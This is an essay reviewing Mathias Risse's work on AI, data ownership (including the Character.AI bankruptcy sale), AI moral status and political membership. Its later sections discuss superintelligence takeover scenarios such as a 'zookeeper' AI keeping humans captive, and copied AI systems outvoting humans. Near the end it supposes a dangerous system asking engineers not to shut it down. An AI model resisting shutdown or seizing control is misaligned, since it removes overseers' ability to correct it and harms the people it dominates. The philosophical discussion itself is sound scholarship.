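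The attorneys general pointed out that Character.AI had promised not to sell personal information. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that under the opening bid, from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, the chats would pass to the buyer without users' further consent and the company's privacy promises would end when the sale closed. The bidder was a day old when Character.AI chose it, and Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge made the company name the bidder's backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors. The court also ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to the North Carolina attorney general.

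Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction for Character.ai. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), posted on 2 December, valued the bid at over $32 million and listed the brand, the website and apps, and the AI models among the assets the buyer would receive. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that the deal also covered user accounts and that a court hearing was still to come.

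The attorneys general are mostly defending individuals as known, meaning as people whom others hold information about. A teenager who confided in a chatbot that posed as a therapist has a claim to privacy that does not depend on any pattern across many people's data, and Risse's rights to data protection cover that claim. His theory of collective ownership fits these chats badly, since nobody thinks the public should own them. For such chats, the comparison of data with personhood, which Risse sets aside, seems more accurate.

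But the buyer also gets the AI models. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, wants the court to establish how the company built the models before anyone buys them, because it may have used data it had no right to collect. If the company trained them on users' conversations, the models contain patterns that millions of people produced, and deleting one user's chats afterwards would barely change the models. Risse's argument fits this case. By his reasoning, the company's engineers deserve pay for their work, but the buyer should not gain exclusive control over the patterns, even if every user had agreed to the sale.

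### Who would be in charge?

Stemplowski extends Risse's reasoning to labour. Nearly everyone works, so by the same logic the products of labour should be common too. He observes that they are not, because the economic system depends on the accumulation of capital. Risse could reply that workers agree to a wage, while most people leave data behind without any bargain. This reply helps only a little, because many users do accept a company's terms in return for a free service, and manufactured goods also depend on science and language that many people produced over time.

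A better reply concedes that data are not special if, as Rawls holds, society may set fair rules for dividing everything that cooperation produces, including wages and profits. A tax on data companies might then be enough to make the division fair. But a tax would not give citizens a say over which predictions companies make and how they use them. Collective control therefore has a firmer basis in self-government, the value behind Risse's right for groups as known, than in the fact that many people made the patterns in the data.

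De Ruvo admires Risse's argument about data and places it close to the work of the Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà, who insisted that privacy is a public matter. His worry about combining Marx with Rawls is strongest on fair pay for firms, where his criticism of how Risse treats platforms is justified. Rawls could accept a regulated company that earns a profit, while a Marxist would ask why a private company should own the computers at all. A company without rivals can charge what it likes if the market sets the pay, while officials must work out what the analysis was worth if a public body sets it.

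Risse says further work must settle what broadly shared control would mean. One answer is a data commons, which *Data commons* (van Maanen, Ducuing and Fia, 2024) defines as a community that governs data collectively and sustainably. Open Future (2022) recommends that a commons have rules about access, democratic oversight by a trusted community and a clear public purpose. A commons could work for patients who share a disease or for a town's traffic data, but the holders of 21 million chatbot accounts are hardly a community. Predictions also affect people who never supplied any data. A state could act for everyone, but it might use the data against its own citizens.

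Risse has since described a state that does this in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, which compares China, the United States and the European Union. The piece is undated, but he mentions the twenty-year prison sentence that the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai received in February 2026, and it was online by 30 May 2026. He argues that regulation serves human rights only where a government can enforce its rules, has leading AI developers within its reach and is committed to rights. He thinks each of the three powers meets at most two of these conditions.

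China can enforce its rules and has strong AI companies. Its 2021 data protection law resembles Europe's on paper and protects citizens from companies, but no independent body oversees the state's own access to their data. The United States has most of the leading developers but no comprehensive federal privacy law, though more than 140 countries have national data protection laws. In the Character.AI case, state attorneys general and a bankruptcy judge had to provide much of the protection that a federal law might have provided. The European Union has the strongest commitment to rights, but American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models.

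Risse also writes that a global moratorium on frontier AI development would be sensible, a question he left open in the book. He grants that calling for one without a theory of how to achieve it is only "a wish". For the United States he recommends federal privacy legislation, stronger agencies and a return to the policies of the Biden years, and he does not mention collective ownership. A future Congress could adopt these measures, but the companies that collect the data would still control the patterns in it.

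## The moral status of AI and politics shared with machines

The last two chapters of Risse's book move from companies that predict what people do to machines that might act in people's place. In the tenth chapter, *God, Golem, and Gadget Worshippers* (2023), he asks how technology affects the search for a meaningful life. He starts from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought people find meaning by getting beyond their own limits and connecting with something of value outside themselves, as a botanist does by describing a new species. Nozick called this "limited transcendence", because a finite life can achieve it without God. Nozick said little about technology, so Risse adds ideas from Don Ihde, who studied how instruments shape experience, and Hannah Arendt, who wrote about how made objects give human life a lasting setting. Every attempt at transcendence involves tools, such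 as the botanist's microscope and camera, but tools can also play the wrong part in it.

In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described "gadget worshippers" who leave decisions to machines they overrate, partly to avoid blame if things go wrong. As Dolgov reads the chapter, people who hand over more and more control of their lives lose their freedom to act, so Risse wants them to limit how much they hand over and keep making the choices that give their lives meaning.

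Wiener's complaint weakens somewhat as machines improve, because fewer people who rely on them are mistaken about what they can do. A man who asks a chatbot to write his wedding vows may well get better vows, but the trouble is that he did not write them. Nozick's idea explains this problem better than Wiener's does, since even a machine that deserves all the credit people give it cannot connect someone to what he values on his behalf.

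In the final chapter, *Moral Status and Political Membership* (2023), Risse considers machines that might have claims of their own. He distinguishes two ways AI could enter human life. In the "slow and relatively harmonious" scenario, people have time to adjust. In the "fast and radical" one, machines design better machines and soon far exceed human intelligence.

### When would a machine count?

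Smashing a neighbour's laptop wrongs the neighbour, not the laptop, because a laptop has no interests and so no moral status. In an earlier paper, *Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence and Heideggerian Technoskepticism* (2019), Risse argued that some machines may plausibly acquire moral status well before anyone builds one equal to a human being.

Risse relied partly on four categories from James Moor, a philosopher of computing. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions can help or harm people. An implicit ethical agent has safeguards in its design, like a cash machine that limits withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent can weigh moral considerations and work out what to do when they conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will or the other features that people usually attribute to themselves. He thought it implausible to give explicit ethical agents no moral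 consideration.

But Moor classifies machines by what they can do, while a being's moral status depends on whether others can wrong it. A newborn baby has full moral status even though it cannot weigh moral considerations, and a program that weighed them very well might have none if it felt and wanted nothing.

Risse's other argument avoids this difficulty. He reviewed the main theories of the mind and found that none excludes machines. If souls exist apart from bodies, silicon could host one, for all anyone knows. If consciousness emerges when matter is organised in the right way, that matter may not have to be carbon. Functionalists can easily accept machine minds because they define a mental state by the job it does, much as a kidney is whatever keeps the body's chemistry in balance. Daniel Dennett considered general AI possible in principle, though he thought it would cost too much to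 be worth building. John Searle was more sceptical. He imagined himself following written rules for answering messages in Chinese without understanding a word, and concluded that running a program does not produce understanding.

Risse left that debate aside and concluded that machines will "quite plausibly" have some moral status. His survey supports the weaker conclusion that nobody can yet rule this out, since machine minds could be possible in principle even if no machine ever has one.

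Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Risse cites, proposed that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. In an interview published as Carnegie Council's *IA et droits de l'homme* (2019), Risse said that people who would respect a self-conscious machine less because it was silicon could be accused of "carbon chauvinism", though he called this a radical view. The principle covers only beings whose experience is the same, and a machine's experience might differ from a human's. It might be self-conscious but unable to suffer, or its owner might pause it for a year without its noticing. Risse expects that people will need more kinds of moral status than they use now.

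People's feelings are a poor guide to whether a machine has moral status. In *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*, Risse (2018) describes an American colonel who called off a mine-clearing exercise because he found it inhumane to watch a robot keep crawling as it lost its legs one by one. The robot almost certainly felt nothing. If people can pity a machine that simple, they will find it hard to judge the moral status of one that talks about its fears.

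### Who belongs to the political community?

A being can deserve moral consideration without deserving a vote. Risse asks whether taking part in politics requires some capacity beyond intelligence and self-consciousness. One candidate is rationality, meaning the ability to weigh reasons and answer to others for one's choices.

Risse compares machines with animals, whose moral status has also been treated separately from their political standing. Kymlicka (2022), in *Membership Rights for Animals*, observes that people increasingly accept the moral status of animals, while philosophers have written surprisingly little about whether society owes animals membership. Kymlicka thinks membership matters most for domesticated animals. A contributor to GLOBALCIT's *Political Animals* agrees that animals are social and political beings, but asks whether humans must therefore treat them as political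 equals.

Risse pointed out in 2018 that the comparison has a limit, because humans control animals by creating surroundings in which animals are subordinate, and they may be unable to do the same with intelligent machines. This gives people a reason to come to terms with powerful machines, but it doesn't show that the machines deserve membership, since a tyrant can also force people to come to terms.

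Democratic theorists have developed more exact tests for political membership. Some hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Taken literally, that would include trees and viruses, which have interests of a sort, so the principle needs a limit, and conscious experience is a plausible one. Others would include everyone subject to the law. On a demanding version of this view, a member must be a legal person and be able both to follow the law and to judge whether its authority is legitimate. Legislators could make an AI system a legal person, as they have done with companies and rivers. Following the law is harder, as Henry Prakken found in 2017 when he examined self-driving cars and Dutch traffic law. Vague and conflicting rules made it difficult to ensure that the cars would comply. Judging legitimacy takes moral reasoning, and theorists disagree about whether a machine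 could ever reason morally in the relevant sense.

The best test probably combines the two principles and requires a member both to have something at stake and to be able to take part. A machine that could suffer but not deliberate would then deserve protection without a vote, as a small child does. This test is more precise than one of rationality alone because it explains why a machine that deliberated brilliantly but experienced nothing might have no claim to a share in government.

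Even a machine that passed the combined test would create a problem for elections, because "one person, one vote" relies on people being able to tell what counts as one person. As Risse has since noted, engineers can copy an AI system perfectly and run the copies in parallel. In a country with 50 million human voters, a company that ran 60 million copies of one qualified system would control a majority if each copy could vote. If all the copies shared one vote, those that had since learned different things would have no vote of their own.

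### What would a superintelligence owe humans?

In the fast scenario, humans would depend on the status that machines gave them. Risse thinks philosophers are badly unprepared for this. Because they disagree about what morality is, they cannot predict what a far greater intelligence would value. They also disagree about what a mind is, so they cannot say how much such a being would resemble a human.

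Risse framed the problem in 2018 as a dispute between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume thought that reason does not set goals. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could have any goal, including making as many paperclips as possible, and humans might have no way to persuade it that this was a mistake.

Kant tried to derive morality from reason. As Risse reconstructs the argument, things have value only because rational beings choose them. Anyone who values anything must therefore value the capacity to choose. Other rational beings have the same capacity, so a being that overrides theirs to get what it wants contradicts itself. If Kant was right, a superintelligence would treat humans well. It might also set them a moral example, because it would lack the small-group loyalties that Risse thinks people inherited from the Stone Age.

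A superintelligence may have to value its own power to choose, but it does not obviously follow that it must value anyone else's, and this is the weakest step in the argument. Risse admits that many able philosophers reject Kant's view. People who are unsure should prepare for Hume to be right, because they lose little if Kant turns out to be right. This fits Risse's advice in 2018, when he urged developers to align the values of AI systems with human values long before any superintelligence exists.

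He also turned to Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people who fear attack will accept a common authority. Several superintelligences might make such an arrangement among themselves, but it would not necessarily benefit humans. Risse found more hope in T. M. Scanlon's idea that valuable things call for an appropriate response, because the abilities of the human brain arguably deserve respect. But he conceded that humans have seldom respected animals for their own remarkable abilities.

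In the book, Risse adds a scenario based on public reason to the dozen possible outcomes of an intelligence explosion listed by Max Tegmark, from whom he also takes the stages of life. Tegmark's outcomes include a benevolent dictator that runs society, a "zookeeper" that keeps some humans in captivity and an "enslaved god" that humans control. In many of them one side rules the other, though Tegmark also imagined peaceful coexistence based on property rights. In Risse's scenario, humans and superintelligences would share political institutions, respect each other's form of intelligence, and justify basic decisions by reasons that both could accept. Neither would have to adopt the other's idea of a good life, and the settlement would naturally include the right to exercise human intelligence.

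Hume raised a problem for this hope in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak to make their resentment felt. He thought humans should treat them gently but would owe them no justice, since rules of justice develop among beings who gain from keeping them. After an intelligence explosion, humans would be in the position of those creatures. Rawls also assumed that the parties to a just society have roughly similar powers. Public reason describes how a superintelligence could treat humans as fellow citizens, but gives it no motive to do so unless it already cares about justifying itself to them. Developers would have to instil that concern beforehand, so Risse's scenario depends on their solving the alignment problem.

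### Would public reason survive?

Kehlenbach doubts that public reason would still exist by then, and does not see how it alone could withstand general AI. He quotes Risse's claim that technology "delineates what possibilities of being human are available", and takes him to mean that advanced AI would change how people understand life. He argues that a change that deep would also overturn the moral and political ideas people needed to manage it. Rawls's idea of justice might no longer apply, or people might no longer be able to form it. Kehlenbach calls this technological determinism, because invention seems to follow a fixed course, and society can neither steer it nor foresee how it will change relations among people.

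Risse has a fair answer to the charge of determinism. He devotes a chapter to the Amish, who have chosen their technologies for generations, so he can hardly think that nobody has a choice. In January 2023 he wrote that technical advance would continue "for the time being", if only because of geopolitical rivalry. That reason is political, since governments create the rivalry and have sometimes restrained it, as they did when they agreed to limit nuclear tests.

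But this answer is hard to apply between states. The Amish decide within one community, and public reason mainly concerns citizens of the same state, which Americans and Chinese are not. Rawls later sketched an international version, but it also assumes peoples willing to live by common terms. If rivalry between states drives AI development, citizens who reason well with one another at home still cannot slow it much on their own.

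History gives Risse some support on whether public reason could survive. Rawls traced political liberalism back to the Reformation, which broke up the religious unity of western Europe. Toleration grew out of the conflict that followed, so people can lose a shared view of the world and still find terms on which to live together. But this took more than a century of wars, and neither Catholics nor Protestants were vastly more intelligent than the other. The precedent offers some reassurance about the slow scenario, but in the fast one people would not have that much time, and Kehlenbach's objection holds.

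### Speculation and the pace of AI

Both reviewers are uneasy about how much Risse writes about the future. Dolgov considers probability the weak point of all such work, though he grants that such work can change what people discuss. Kehlenbach thinks technology companies promote talk of world-changing AI as marketing, and that this talk distracts from present problems. He also points out that Risse discussed the metaverse, the virtual world that Mark Zuckerberg's company was promoting, which had nearly collapsed by the time the book was out.

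The companies have made real progress, though Kehlenbach may be right to suspect their motives. Risse wrote in the preface that people were "nowhere near" an intelligence explosion, but added that this might describe the state of engineering rather than the time remaining. He thought a few major breakthroughs could transform the field, and pointed to recent advances in game-playing and language processing. By late 2026 AI systems had become far more capable, so Risse was right not to infer a long wait from the technology's limits in 2022.

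Risse was more cautious about consciousness, writing in 2023 that conscious AI might arrive in decades, in centuries or never. Greater capability does not show that he was too cautious. Chess programs, for example, could beat every human player for years without anyone having to conclude that they were conscious. A functionalist might count greater capability as some evidence of a mind, but someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology would not.

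### Structural stalemate

In an undated commentary for Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights, written after the book, Risse argues that such disagreements may never end. He describes a "structural stalemate" in which several answers to a basic question remain reasonable, nobody can decisively refute any of them, and sharper definitions do not bring people closer to agreement. He thinks this is true of consciousness, moral status, free will and personal identity. He adds that even if philosophers settled these questions, their concepts might not fit AI, because people developed ideas such as consent and responsibility for beings with one body and one continuous life.

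Risse worries more about false certainty than about uncertainty. Regulators in a hurry may adopt a working definition that people later mistake for established truth. Companies could cite the "welfare" of their models to resist transparency, and governments could invoke AI rights to complicate accountability. But he also writes that if an AI system were conscious, treating it as mere property would be a moral catastrophe.

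Risse's five practical proposals are meant to work while the questions stay open. Lawmakers should admit the uncertainty and write laws with expiry dates and mandatory reviews. They should give developers, deployers and operators clear duties, and insist on human accountability wherever the state uses coercion, as in criminal justice and immigration. Where harm is grave and irreversible, as with lethal force, rights should set firm limits. Finally, he wants governments to treat the moral status of AI as a question of moral risk. They should avoid designs that resemble gratuitous cruelty and demand openness from companies that make claims about model welfare. Protecting humans should come first unless there is strong evidence of competing claims.

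In the same commentary, Risse writes that AI does not allow people to "bracket" questions such as who counts as a person or a holder of rights. He does not say what this means for public reason, but it seems to weaken the role he gives it in the book. Citizens who use public reason set aside their deepest disagreements, as they can when they set a tax rate. But if citizenship depends on consciousness, they can't decide whether a machine should be a citizen without deciding whether it is conscious. A believer who thinks only God can give a soul and a functionalist who thinks a program could have a mind disagree about that. Citizens also address public reasons to one another, so they must already know who their fellow citizens are. Abortion raises a similar problem, because people can't easily set aside their disagreement about the moral status of a fetus.

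Public reason can still offer a good deal of guidance. People with opposed views of consciousness could all accept compulsory reviews or a ban on pointlessly cruel designs, since these measures do little harm if the machine feels nothing. Public reason helps much less when caution could do serious harm, for instance when engineers want to shut down a dangerous system that asks them not to.

In one respect, it is easier to decide whether machines may exercise power over people than whether they may become citizens. A system that decides which prisoners to release exercises the state's power over them. Under Risse's proposal on accountability, a human would have to answer for that decision however capable the system was, and nobody would first need to know whether it was conscious.
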